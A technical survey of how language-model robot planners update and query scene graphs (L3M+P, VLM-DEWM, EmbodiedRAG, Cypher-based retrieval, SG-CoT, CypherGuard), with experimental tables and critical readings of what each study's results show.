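The update leaves the nodes unchanged, and the example house still has eight edges. M1 is now in the hallway by inference, because H1 is. If the store also held (M1, in, lounge) as a separate edge, the update would have to remove that too. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, a man named Gary carries a red pen from one bedroom to another and puts it on a table. Recording that single sentence takes two removals and two additions, because Gary changes rooms and the pen moves from his hand to the table.

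A language model writes the two sets, but it sees only the edges that a retrieval step has selected from the graph. This step usually shows the model a list of object names, lets it choose the relevant ones and fetches the edges around them. This works badly when people describe an object instead of naming it, because a name like "M1" doesn't indicate that the object is the lounge table.

L3M+P therefore has the model turn the sentence into a small query graph of unidentified things: some mug, some table, some shelf, and an "on" edge between the mug and the table. A search program compares these with the stored nodes by similarity of meaning, tries the plausible assignments and keeps the one whose nodes and edges fit best. M1 and M2 fit "some mug" equally well, but only M1 is on a table, so the search chooses M1. If the person had said only "I moved the mug to the shelf", the query graph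 would have had no such edge to tell the two mugs apart.

The model then reads the retrieved edges and the report, and lists the edges to remove and add. Before these changes take effect, a verifier outside the model checks their syntax and types against the PDDL domain file, which lists the permitted predicates and the types of object each one takes. If "on" requires a piece of furniture, (M1, on, hallway) fails. The error message goes back into the prompt, and the model tries again until the update passes. The verifier doesn't check whether an update is true, so one that put M1 on the wrong shelf would pass.

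*NeSyFS* (2026) also stores a planning agent's knowledge as triplets and uses the model in a similar way. The model compares the triplets from a new observation with the stored triplets about the same objects and lists the outdated stored ones for replacement.

LLM+P, the earlier system that L3M+P extends, needed a description of the initial state for every task. In L3M+P, the retrieved edges become the PDDL initial state, and the model writes only the goal. The model therefore cannot invent facts about where objects are at planning time, though it can still introduce errors earlier, when it writes updates to the graph.

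### What retrieval and verification add

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a text-based household simulator. Simulated people randomly move objects, use lights and taps, and answer phones, and the agent receives a sentence about each change. Occasionally it gets a task, such as washing dishes or bringing someone food. GPT-4o wrote the updates and the goals. The researchers compared each update with the correct one and tested each plan against the true state of the house.

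| Variant | Correct updates (%) | Correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial graph, never updated | – | 67.5 |
| Full graph in context | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| Full graph in context, with verifier | 71 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 77.5 | 80 |
| Ordinary retrieval, with verifier | 92.5 | 85 |
| Search-based retrieval | 96 | 87.5 |
| Search-based retrieval, with verifier (L3M+P) | 98 | 90 |

The agent in the first row, which ignored every report, is the baseline for the others. It still solved 67.5% of the tasks because most didn't involve anything that had changed. Other methods could therefore gain at most 32.5 percentage points. L3M+P gained 22.5, and the variant with the full graph in context gained only 5.

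The verifier helped most with ordinary retrieval, where it added 15 points to update accuracy. It added 2 points with search-based retrieval and made no real difference with the full graph in context. The plan scores are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 tasks, so the gap between the last two rows may come from a single plan.

Every variant keeps its state in a graph, so the experiment compares ways of updating a graph. It doesn't show how a graph compares with a transcript or a plain list of facts.

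With retrieval, L3M+P also used 67.6% fewer tokens per successful update than the variant that read the full graph. Planning was on average 12.5 times faster when the initial state contained only the retrieved edges rather than the whole graph, even counting the time for retrieval.

### How one bad write spoils a later plan

In one error from the variant with the full graph in context, GPT-4o was told that Jessica had turned off the overhead light in the laundry room. The correct update removes the fact that the light is on. GPT-4o instead removed the edge that placed the light in the laundry room and added nothing. The graph then still listed the light as on but no longer placed it in any room.

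Agarwal and colleagues found that most failed plans had a correct goal but relied on an incorrect stored state. In one case, someone asked the robot to turn off all lights and taps because the bills were high. GPT-4o wrote a correct goal, that no light or tap should be on. But the planner took its initial state from the graph, which wrongly listed the laundry light as on, so the plan included an action to turn it off and failed.

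The errors that remain in the full system mostly come from retrieval. When retrieval leaves out a fact the model needs, the model invents one. An omission can also make an update to the graph incomplete. In the mug report, if the retrieved edges include H1 but not (M1, on, T1), the model can add the new location but has no old edge to remove. The graph then has M1 in two places, and a classical planner accepts both facts and may send the robot to either place.

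A model that reads only part of the graph occasionally lacks a fact. Reading the full graph would prevent these omissions, but it gave the worst updates in the table, with the model often editing the wrong fact.

### Seeing a change and hearing about it

Another experiment used AI2-THOR, a simulator with furnished 3D homes. One version of L3M+P updated its graph from what the robot saw and what people said, and the other only from what the robot saw. While the robot worked, clean dishes got dirty again, new dirty dishes appeared, and objects moved. Each task had 20 instances, and the figures are success rates in percent.

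| Task | Seeing and hearing | Seeing only |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 65 | 15 |
| Wash dishes | 85 | 0 |
| Clean the bed | 90 | 5 |
| Discard broken objects | 70 | 10 |
| Keep food cold | 65 | 55 |

This test compares sources of updates. Both versions keep a graph, so the test provides no evidence on whether a graph is better than none.

It also causes problems for the version without speech, which makes a new plan only when an action fails. A plate that gets dirty in another room doesn't make any action fail, so the robot washes the dishes in its existing plan and stops. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a robot that actively looked around would do better but take longer. Some of the reports the robot heard in the simulator didn't match what had happened, and L3M+P wrote them to the graph anyway, which caused some of its failures.

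### Recording what the robot itself has done

The robot's own actions are the most predictable source of change, and a system that doesn't record them soon has a wrong map. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that fetches a blue ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. The next instruction is to put the same ball on the table. If the system looks up the ball in the original map, it sends the robot back under the table instead of to the conifer.

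One solution is to write the expected effect of each action to the graph. But actions fail, and a robot that drops M2 on the way to the sink should not record M2 as being in the sink. Tang, Jia and colleagues borrow the remedy from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all don't. VLM-DEWM has a rule of this kind for each action:

| Action | Must hold before | Changes to the stored state | Undo if |
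|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The object is clear | Detach it from its place, delete its "on" edges, record that the robot holds it | The gripper signals a slip |
| Place it | The robot holds it | Fix its position at the new place, add an "on" edge, record that the robot is idle | The contact force is too high |
| Insert A into B | A and B are aligned | Add an "inserted" edge, record that the robot is idle | The torque is too high or the arm stalls |

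If the robot carries mug M1 from table T1 to shelf H1, picking it up deletes "M1 on T1" and placing it adds "M1 on H1". The changes become final only if the robot's controller reports success and the camera then confirms the expected result. After the pick-up, the mug has to move with the gripper. After the placement, it has to be at rest on H1 within a set tolerance. If the success report or the camera confirmation is missing, the stored state returns to what it was before the action.

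The system updates the position and the "on" edge together because it stores them separately. A semantic graph holds labels, states and relations, and a geometric layer holds each object's precise pose and an estimate of its uncertainty. Every object node in the graph links to its entry in the geometric layer. The planner reads the graph, while distance and containment checks use the geometric layer.

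Undoing a write restores a consistent state, but that state may be wrong. If the mug slips out of the gripper in the hallway, the restored state places it in the gripper or on the table when it is actually on the floor. VLM-DEWM therefore diagnoses the failure after a rollback. It compares the state the model predicted with the state the camera now shows, lists the differences and asks the model for a new plan. For example, "Expected: holding; actual: idle" suggests a lost grip, so the robot searches for the part.

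In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate model judges the outcome of every manipulation, and only outcomes it confirms can change the graph. It sees the current camera images and a description of what a successful action should leave behind. It doesn't see the planner's reasoning, so the planner's confidence can't influence its judgment.

The judge was right 93.3% of the time on average across 90 moments from three robots, 30 each from completed, unfinished and failed actions. It accepted every real success, but also 6.7% of the failures and 13.3% of the unfinished actions. Each of these errors would write something false to the graph.

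MessyMem records what each action reveals, such as that a drawer is locked. A vision-language model looks at a series of frames from the action and writes what they show to the object's node, including the reason for any failure. New values overwrite old ones. The system also links images to the nodes to keep details missing from the written record, such as the name on a cup.

A household robot can need more in its graph than accurate object labels and positions. Banwasi and colleagues measured what each kind of entry contributes in a simulated kitchen, where the robot did 25 tasks in a row over more than three hours. With only labels and positions, it achieved 49.1% of the possible progress. Adding the results of actions raised this to 65.2%, and adding linked images as well raised it to 80.0%. Adding images without the results of actions did not help (47.9%). In a shorter test with a locked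 cabinet, recording the results of actions raised progress from 50% to 88%.

### How well VLM-DEWM keeps track

Tang, Jia and colleagues report improvements in state tracking from 56% to 93% and in recovery from below 5% to 95%, but the two figures come from different experiments. In the first experiment, each system attempted a simulated assembly job 50 times, with parts spread over three zones. In the second, a robot wandered through a simulated town for 240 steps and then answered 50 questions, such as whether there was a bank or whether a bench was near the park. In the third, a real robot arm had to fit a part while the experimenters made the part slip, put an obstacle in the way or moved the target.

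All three systems in the comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did a full-context baseline that had only past images and text. SAGE stores its memory as a text log of dialogue between agents. GEAR builds a graph from the first observations and never changes it. In the table, "tracking" is the percentage of objects outside the camera's view whose stored state was correct, and all other figures are also percentages.

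| System | Assembly: success | Assembly: tracking | Town: correct answers | Town: tracking | Real robot: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-DEWM | 94 | 100 | 94 | 92.7 | 95 |
| SAGE | 72 | 83.3 | 52 | 56.1 | 0 |
| GEAR | 0 | – | 74 | – | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 28 | 39.7 | – | 29.3 | 0 |

GEAR's results are the paper's best evidence for the importance of writing to the graph. In the town, where the task was to remember what the robot had seen, GEAR's fixed graph supported more correct answers than SAGE's log. But GEAR never succeeded in the assembly job, where every step moves a part. Tang, Jia and colleagues attribute this to outdated locations, since the graph still listed a part in its old place after the robot had moved it.

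The rise from 56% to 93% comes from the comparison with SAGE in the town. The simulator supplied perfect outlines and exact positions for all objects, so the figure measures record-keeping without the errors of a real camera. The three tracking scores for the town exactly match 38, 23 and 12 correct out of 41, which suggests they come from a single set of 41 objects.

The baselines are weaker than they may appear. Tang, Jia and colleagues reproduced SAGE and GEAR and adapted them to the robot tasks themselves. The papers they cite for the two systems are about self-improving agents with memory and retrieval for text questions, not robots. A memory designed for robots, such as L3M+P's, would have been a harder test.

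The recovery figure may overstate how often VLM-DEWM recovered, because the results table covers 60 trials and the experimenters disturbed only 20 of them. In those 20, VLM-DEWM identified the cause of the failure at once in 6 cases and after several attempts in another 11. If it succeeded in exactly those 17 and in all 40 undisturbed trials, its total would be 57 out of 60, or 95%, but its recovery rate would be 17 out of 20, or 85%. The table gives all baselines 0%, not "below 5%". On this reading, that 0% would also cover the 40 undisturbed trials, so the baselines may have been unable to do the task at all, whether or not they could recover.

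Tang, Jia and colleagues also removed one component at a time and ran 20 trials of the real task with each version:

| Version | Success (%) | Tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95 | 100 |
| No geometric layer | 0 | 0 |
| No semantic graph | 0 | 0 |
| No record of task progress | 90 | 100 |
| No record of the robot's current phase of action | 55 | 97.5 |

Without the geometric layer, the system could still answer 60% of questions about the scene, but it couldn't detect that an object had moved. Without the graph, the model had only raw coordinates and couldn't produce even a first step. That result is hard to interpret because the system presents objects to its model only through the graph, so removing it leaves the model with no objects to name. The record of task progress mainly reduces the number of calls to the model, which rose from 54 to 266 without it. The system uses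 the record of the current phase (approaching, holding, placing) to distinguish a dropped part from a blocked path. Without that record, the robot repeated the same failed action.

None of these versions removes the rollback or the rule that a new object must be seen twice. The experiments therefore show that the whole system works on these tasks, but not how much of its success comes from treating updates as transactions.

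### Who may create a node

Creating a node is a bigger commitment than moving an edge because it changes which objects count as existing. Any component that can create nodes can add one for an invented object, which will then pass an existence check.

Suppose someone asks the robot to fetch the kettle from the cabinet C1, and the house has no kettle. L3M+P creates nodes only for objects the robot has seen, never from language alone, so the kettle can't enter the graph and a goal that names it fails in the planner. But the search step can undermine this protection, because it accepts every stored object whose similarity is close to that of the best match, so it always returns at least one candidate, however poor. For "a kettle inside a cabinet", the best match in the example house is M2, the mug inside C1. The model then receives facts about M2 along with the request for a kettle, and it may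 write a goal for the mug. Agarwal and colleagues report no test with an object that doesn't exist.

The rule also causes a problem when the person is right. If someone bought a kettle this morning and put it in cabinet C1, L3M+P can't record the kettle until the robot has opened the cabinet and seen it. Until then, the graph has no node for the kettle, so L3M+P can't plan to fetch it.

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which checks and repairs plans on a graph, makes the opposite choice and inserts the objects and relations in an instruction directly into the graph. "Get the potato from the fridge" adds a potato inside the fridge. The kettle would likewise get a node and an edge to C1, and a plan to fetch it would pass every check against the graph. The robot would discover the error only when it opened the cabinet and found a mug.

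If the instruction doesn't include a location, GAVEL estimates which room the object is in and rules out each room that the robot searches without finding it. For a kettle that doesn't exist, the robot would therefore search the whole house. The tests of GAVEL didn't include this case, since every instruction had a reference plan that worked. They do show that adding objects to the graph from an instruction is error-prone even when the objects exist. Of the 38 failures that remained in one experiment, 21 came from the step that extracts objects from the instruction.

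A node can also be marked as unconfirmed. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019), two of whom later worked on L3M+P, add an unknown object, such as a kettle, as "hypothetical" in *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots*. The planner may use the hypothetical kettle, but the plan must include an action to look for a real one. If the robot finds one, it makes a new plan with the real kettle. If it doesn't, it uses a set of rules to work out which assumption was wrong and tells the person that there is no kettle there. The paper demonstrates this on a robot but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

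*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues) attaches a test to each such entry. When a language model proposes that there may be a kettle in C1, the entry also states that the robot must be at C1, and C1 must be open, before the robot can check. The planner schedules the test along with the task. One hypothesis can depend on another, so the system tests "the kettle is red" only if there is a kettle. The system records refuted hypotheses so that the model doesn't propose them again.

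In these two systems, the guess comes from a person's request or from a model working on one. *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026) applies the same idea to locations. A language model guesses where a missing object is, and the system stores the guess in a separate belief graph. If the robot looks there and the object is absent, the planner replaces the guess.

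Whether a node is marked hypothetical or confirmed matters more than where its name came from. The existence check has to allow actions that search for a hypothetical object and block those that assume it is there. If the check treated a hypothetical kettle like a confirmed mug, the robot could promise someone tea without knowing whether there is a kettle. If it rejected all unconfirmed nodes, the robot could never look for the kettle.

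## Reading from the graph: queries in place of recall

A correct graph helps only if the right facts reach the plan. Language models invent objects and return old locations even when the correct facts are in the context window, so writing out the whole graph there may not prevent these errors. If the model writes a query instead, the database returns only the matching entries. The model then takes the identifier for the plan, such as M2, from a short result it has just read rather than from a long text or patterns learned in training.

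### From a question to an identifier

To write a query, the model has to know what kinds of things the graph contains. Its prompt therefore includes the schema, which lists the kinds of nodes and edges and their properties, but none of the actual objects. A schema for the example house could look like this:

```
(Room   {name})
(Object {name, class, position, state})

(Object)-[:IN_ROOM]->(Room)
(Object)-[:INSIDE]->(Object)
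(Object)-[:ON]->(Object)
(Room)-[:CONNECTED_TO]->(Room)
```

Round brackets hold nodes, square brackets hold edges, and arrows show the direction of each edge. The schema stays the same length however many objects the house contains.

Suppose someone asks for the mug nearest the sink. The model could write this Cypher query:

```
MATCH (s:Object {class: 'sink'}),
      (m:Object {class: 'mug'})-[:ON|INSIDE]->(h:Object)
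RETURN m.name, h.name,
       point.distance(h.position, s.position) AS metres
ORDER BY metres
```

In plain language: find the sink, find every mug along with whatever it is on or inside, calculate how far that holder is from the sink, and list the results with the shortest distance first. The database returns two rows:

```
M2   C1   2.5
M1   T1   6.5
```

The nearest mug is M2, and the same row lists its location as cabinet C1. The agent can copy both names directly into the plan.

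If someone asks the robot to put M1 in the dishwasher, the model can first look for one:

```
MATCH (d:Object {class: 'dishwasher'})
RETURN d.name
```

This query looks up the name of every object of class "dishwasher", and the database returns no rows. The model therefore has no identifier for a dishwasher, though it could still make one up.

In Ray and colleagues' system, the model can write up to five queries before it answers. Text generation pauses after each query while the database runs it, and the result is added to the prompt, so the model can fix a failed query or use one result to write the next query. Given "Bring me the bag from the lounge" in a building with several bags, the model queries for bags in a lounge, gets the identifier O1 and puts it in the PDDL goal. L3M+P also shows its model only part of the graph, but a search program, not the model, selects that part.

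### Work that moves to the database

Language models are unreliable at arithmetic over long lists, and a database is not. Some of the test questions that Ray and colleagues print show how much of the work can move:

| Question | Work for the database |
|---|---|
| Which poles are within 5 metres of a fence? | Calculate distances and keep the short ones |
| There is a rock on the road. Which rock is it? | Follow containment from the road down to the rock |
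| How many of each object type are there? | Group the objects and count them |
| How many objects are in places within 6 hops of the bag's place? | Follow connections outward and count |

Containment often runs through several layers. M2, for example, is in the kitchen only by way of the cabinet C1. A single query can cover both steps:

```
MATCH (m:Object {class: 'mug'})
      -[:ON|INSIDE|IN_ROOM*]->(r:Room {name: 'kitchen'})
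RETURN count(DISTINCT m)
```

The asterisk means "follow one or more such edges", and the answer is 1. Without the asterisk the answer would be 0.

The model still has to choose what to calculate. According to Neo4j's *Spatial functions*, point.distance gives the straight-line distance between two points in Cartesian coordinates. That line may pass through a wall, so if "nearest" means the shortest drive, the model has to query for a route instead. The database returns no warning if the model uses the wrong measure.

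### Selecting nodes by similarity

Some systems retrieved parts of a scene graph before the Cypher interface existed. In SayPlan, a language model opened and closed parts of the graph until it had the information the task required. *EmbodiedRAG* (Booker, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) instead selects nodes by similarity of meaning. Before the robot has seen anything, a model lists what the task will probably involve, such as an egg, a pan and a heat source for "cook an egg". Software turns each node's label into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the nodes closest to the items the model listed, along with the edges between those nodes.

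Retrieval continues during the task. In one run, the planner found that the robot couldn't open a cabinet while holding a bowl, and wrote that it needed somewhere to put the bowl down. That sentence triggered another retrieval, which added a countertop.

GPT-4o-mini attempted 40 kitchen tasks three times each in the AI2-THOR simulator, with 28 attributes recorded for every object. It succeeded in only 6.6% of attempts with the full graph in the context window and only 15.0% with EmbodiedRAG's retrieval and feedback. In one pass through all 40 tasks, the planner's input totaled about 1.3 million tokens with the full graph and 0.5 million with retrieval, even though some full-graph tasks stopped early at the model's input limit. A simpler agent that could request the full list of discovered objects reached 12.5%, just three fewer successes out of 120 than EmbodiedRAG.

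Booker and colleagues also ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. They report that hallucinations more than doubled with the full graph when the robot moved from a small area to a large lab and office, while the retrieval version had none in the large space. In their printed example, the model lost track of its task, described the object list as perhaps some kind of inventory, and asked for more context, but it did not invent an object. Retrieval seems to have kept the instruction from getting lost among hundreds of objects, which is useful but provides little evidence about whether it prevents invented ones.

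Similarity search is still used to find objects. *FRAME* (2026) adapts EmbodiedRAG as a baseline in which the search retrieves 20 candidate objects and GPT-4o-mini ranks them. But similarity in meaning alone can't identify which mug is nearest the sink, because that depends on the objects' positions.

### The Cypher study

Ray and colleagues compared Cypher queries with two other ways of giving a model access to a scene graph. They drove a Spot robot through two environments and built a graph of each with Hydra. The smaller graph covers one floor of an academic building and has 65 objects, 96 places and 5 regions. The larger one is the outdoor map described earlier, of a summer camp about a kilometre across.

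The first task was to answer 100 questions about each graph. The second was instruction grounding, in which the model turns an instruction into a PDDL goal with the right identifiers. For example, "Pick up the box that is closest to the bag" becomes (HOLDING O39). The small graph had 102 instructions and the large one had 82. A goal counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference goal, even if a robot could not have achieved it.

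The full-context baseline received a shortened text version of the graph, with the identifiers, labels, positions and links that the tasks required. In the Python baseline, the model wrote short programs using Hydra's existing programming interface. Ray and colleagues ran the Cypher and Python methods in two versions, one that allowed several attempts and one that allowed exactly one. These are GPT-4.1's success rates in percent:

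| Method | Questions, small graph | Questions, large graph | Instructions, small graph | Instructions, large graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher, several queries | 85 | 77 | 65 | 56 |
| Cypher, one query | 82 | 77 | 55 | 46 |
| Graph in context | 75 | 33 | 65 | 41 |
| Python, several programs | 51 | 32 | 38 | 51 |
| Python, one program | 38 | 31 | 35 | 55 |

On the large graph, Cypher raised the success rate from 33% to 77% on questions and from 41% to 56% on instructions. On the small graph, it helped with questions but tied with the full-context baseline at 65% on instructions. The small graph's 65 objects evidently fit in the context window well enough for that task.

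On the large graph, a single Python program grounded 55% of the instructions, one instruction fewer than Cypher with several queries. Most of the gain there may therefore come from keeping the graph out of the context window, whatever language the model uses to search it. On questions, though, Python did no better than the full-context baseline. Ray and colleagues observe that GPT-4.1 often misused Hydra's interface, whereas the model's training data probably included many examples of Cypher.

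The Cypher method's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. For an instruction about the large graph, the full-context baseline read an average of 582,202 tokens, while the Cypher method read 2,395 tokens of prompt and 1,596 of query results. The Cypher method wrote 942 tokens, compared with the baseline's 56, but its total was still less than a hundredth of the baseline's. Its prompt was almost the same length for both graphs.

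Results depended heavily on the model. With the Cypher interface and several queries allowed, the success rates in percent were:

| Model | Questions, small graph | Questions, large graph | Instructions, small graph | Instructions, large graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94 | 83 | 88 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85 | 77 | 65 | 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74 | 67 | 56 | 55 |
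| GPT-4.1-mini | 69 | 65 | 60 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 8 | 7 | 13 | 15 |

Qwen3-32B, running on one workstation, answered twice as many questions about the large graph by querying it as GPT-4.1 did with the graph in its context window. GPT-4.1-nano failed in almost every test, but writing queries was not its only difficulty, because even with the small graph in context it answered only 3% of questions and carried out 12% of instructions correctly.

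The study measured task success and did not count hallucinated objects. A goal scores zero whether it contains an invented identifier, a real but wrong box or the wrong predicate. Ray and colleagues also chose questions and instructions with a clear correct answer, and the 20 examples they print all refer to things in the graph. Cypher's better scores on questions about distance and containment suggest fewer spatial errors, but they don't show how the model behaves when someone asks for an object that isn't in the graph.

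Queries can also help people find mistakes in the graph. In a demonstration with the Spot robot, a user asked what was in the building and noticed that the graph had a bag labelled as a bicycle. After the user pointed this out, the model wrote a Cypher query that corrected the label, and the robot fetched the bag.

### Separating the planner from the search

When one model both plans and searches, every query and result stays in its context window, and a long search can take up space needed for the task. *Schema-Guided Scene-Graph Reasoning Based on Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (Chen, Sawhney and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two modules. A Reasoner plans and decides which fact to retrieve next, and a Retriever writes a Python program to extract it from the graph. Both modules receive the schema but not the graph itself.

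Suppose the task is to pick up a red box in another room. The Reasoner sends a plain-language query for the doors that connect rooms 1 and 7. The Retriever's program searches the doors in the graph and finds door 4, which is yellow, locked and at position (5, 3). If the program crashes, the Retriever rewrites it. A separate model checks whether the output answers the query and, if so, passes a summary to the Reasoner. The failed programs never enter the Reasoner's context window.

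Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms on a grid. The questions required several steps, such as finding the colour of the ball in a room next to the one with four grey keys. In the planning tasks, the agent had to find the right key, clear the way to a locked door and pick up an object behind it. The harder version added a second obstacle beyond the door, and none of the worked examples in the prompts included this second obstacle. Each figure is the percentage success rate over 100 trials.

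| Method | Questions | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph in prompt, best of six prompting styles | 67 | 71 | 20 |
| SayPlan | 35 | 18 | 0 |
| One model, good lookup function | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| One model, basic lookup functions | 40 | 58 | 11 |
| Two modules, basic lookup functions | 47 | 93 | 70 |
| Two modules, Retriever writes programs | 98 | 97 | 96 |

The good lookup function returns a node's properties together with those of all its neighbours. The basic functions return either the identifiers of the neighbours or the properties of one node, so the model needs more calls to get the same facts. Replacing the good function with the basic ones was alone enough to cut the single model's score on questions from 86% to 40%. Separating the modules recovered much of the loss in planning but very little on questions, where the ability to write programs mattered more.

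With a good lookup function, one model did almost as well as two modules on both planning tasks, so a designer could get much of the benefit from a better interface. Chen and colleagues had to reimplement SayPlan because its code was not available, and the SayPlan scores come from that version. They note that SayPlan's room-by-room search suits only object search. The graphs were complete, correct and static.

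In VirtualHome, the two-module system completed all eight test tasks in each of two homes, while models given the full graph in their prompt completed five to seven. These models commonly failed by omitting a step, such as planning to put a plum in a garbage can without opening it, although the graph listed the can as closed. The two-module system queries the state of that one object, so the word "closed" makes up much of a short answer. This is evidence that querying helps prevent missed preconditions, but not that it helps prevent invented objects.

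The method helped smaller models only sometimes. In 20 question trials each, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 60%, twice its best score with any other method, but Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-7B did poorly with every method.

### When no object matches, or several do

A planner needs exactly one object for "the mug", but a query may return none or two. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, treat both results as reasons to ask the user. Their system, SG-CoT, compares the properties in the instruction, A(I), with the properties of each object, A(o):

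```
matches = all objects o in the scene for which
          A(o) includes everything in A(I)

no match:         ask what to use instead
one match:        use it
several matches:  ask which one
```

In the example house, "the mug" matches M1 and M2, "the mug in the cabinet" matches only M2, and "the dishwasher" matches nothing. When an instruction doesn't specify which of several matching objects it means, Ray and colleagues instead prompt the model to join the candidates with "or" in the goal, and the planner picks one. That works for "bring me one of the boxes" but could annoy someone who wants a particular mug.

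SG-CoT gives the model two lookup functions, one for nodes and one for edges, and the model alternates between reasoning and lookups. Suppose the instruction is to move the block in the red bowl. The first lookup returns two red bowls, and further lookups show a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other. The model then asks which block the user means, and it can be this specific because it has already found how the candidates differ.

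Rana and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials with a robot arm at a table, 100 of each kind: several objects matched, the target was missing, the instruction was vague ("place something over the green bowl"), or the instruction was clear. If the model asked a question and correctly identified the type of problem, it received the missing information, but if it identified the wrong type, the trial ended as a failure. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The strongest competitor overall was Inner Monologue, an earlier method that feeds observations back to the planner as text.

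| Method | Several match: asked | Several match: completed | None match: asked | None match: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-CoT | 77 | 51 | 96 | 86 |
| SG-CoT, one lookup only | 52 | 40 | 71 | 45 |
| SG-CoT, whole graph in prompt | 32 | 28 | 44 | 36 |
| SG-CoT, graph without edges | 59 | 32 | 84 | 49 |
| Inner Monologue | 70 | 62 | 81 | 48 |

Among these studies, the trials with a missing target come closest to testing for hallucinated objects, because a robot that doesn't ask for clarification has to act on something that isn't there or substitute another object. With SG-CoT, the robot asked in 96% of these trials, compared with 44% when the model had the whole graph in its prompt. The graph's length is unlikely to explain the difference, since it describes only the objects on one table. A lookup that returns nothing makes the absence explicit, while a model given the full graph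 has to infer it from the list of objects. However, the full-graph version also lacked the step-by-step reasoning between lookups, which may account for some of the gap.

SG-CoT did less well when several objects matched the request. It asked questions more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer tasks, 51% compared with 62%. Rana and colleagues point out that a model can pick one of two red blocks and still appear to satisfy the request, which makes this kind of ambiguity easier to miss.

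A robot that questioned every instruction would score perfectly on the ambiguous trials, so the clear trials matter too. The paper doesn't report them separately. If the overall score of 80% for handling ambiguity is a simple average of the four groups, SG-CoT correctly went ahead without a question in about 48 of the 100 clear trials, compared with about 58 for Inner Monologue. That would mean many of SG-CoT's questions were unnecessary. SG-CoT also used 4.2 model calls per task with about 1,140 input tokens each, while Inner Monologue used 2.2 calls with about 130 each.

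In another 200 trials, two robots shared a table, and each could see only part of it. If a lookup returned nothing, a robot could ask the other whether it saw the object. SG-CoT completed 75% of these tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the next best method completed 59%. All the tests took place in simulation. A vision-language model builds the graph from an image in a single pass, and Rana and colleagues warn that the model may invent relations when it is shown real objects.

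### Queries that run and are still wrong

A query helps only if it retrieves the right information. Researchers score text-to-Cypher, the translation of questions into Cypher queries, by running each query and comparing its result with that of a reference query. In *CypherGuard*, Chen and Ozsoy (2026) tested models on CypherBench, a set of 2,348 questions about seven graphs on subjects such as films, basketball and politics. Of GPT-5.4-mini's queries, 93.5% ran without an error but only 63.4% returned the correct result, so roughly three in ten ran normally and returned a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71.8% right, and the older GPT-4o 60.2%.

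These graphs have little in common with a house, so the rates don't carry over directly to a planning agent. The types of mistake do. Chen and Ozsoy sort them into eight families: syntax, edge direction, schema names, stored values, the shape of the pattern, counting, filters and the form of the answer. Only syntax errors reliably stop a query from running. In the example house, some of the others would look like this:

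| Mistake in the query | Result |
|---|---|
| The "inside" arrow runs from the cabinet to the mug | No rows |
| The class is "cup" instead of "mug" | No rows |
| The edge is LOCATED_IN, which the schema doesn't have | No rows |
| The asterisk is missing when counting mugs in the kitchen | 0 instead of 1 |
| The query uses the mugs' own positions, which the graph doesn't store | Both mugs, with no distances |

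The last mistake is easy to make, and it is hard to notice because the query still runs. According to Neo4j, point.distance returns null (no value) if either position is missing or if the two positions use different coordinate systems. If the query also limits the result to the first row, the database returns one of the two mugs arbitrarily, and nothing in the result shows the model that something went wrong.

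A query can also return a wrong count with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the graph stored each connection between rooms as two edges, one in each direction. A query that ignored direction would find four neighbours for the hallway instead of two. Chen and Ozsoy found this mistake in queries about diplomatic relations between countries, where it doubled the number of partners.

Ray and colleagues saw similar problems with scene graphs. All their methods had trouble with questions that crossed several layers. Cypher has an operator for such questions, the asterisk in the kitchen query, but GPT-4.1 used it inconsistently even though the prompt explained it. The prompt also had to include a warning that "point.distance" had replaced an older function called "distance". *PIPE-Cypher* (2026), which describes a way to generate test questions from a company's own graph, also reports that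 models often write useful queries but are less reliable with stored values and edge directions.

The share of queries that run can overstate how many are correct, because Neo4j will run a query that contains a schema mistake. According to Neo4j's *List of notification codes*, an unknown label, such as "Objct" for "Object", triggers a notification with advice to check the spelling, but the query still runs and finds nothing. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) nevertheless takes a successful run as evidence that a query contains no schema mistakes. It reports that GPT-5.5's queries ran at least 91% of the time on each of 11 test sets, while the rate for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell as low as 62%.

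Chen and Ozsoy's CypherGuard tries to catch these mistakes in three stages. First, the model drafts a query using worked examples and 14 rules that another model derived from earlier failures. Ordinary code then corrects edge names and directions that contradict the schema. Finally, the database runs the query. If it returns nothing, the system reverses the arrows and keeps the new version if it returns data. If the reversed query also returns nothing, the system looks up the query's names and values in the database. For example, if the query contains "United States" and the database has only "United States of America", the model receives the stored spelling and writes a new query. The system allows at most three rounds of repair.

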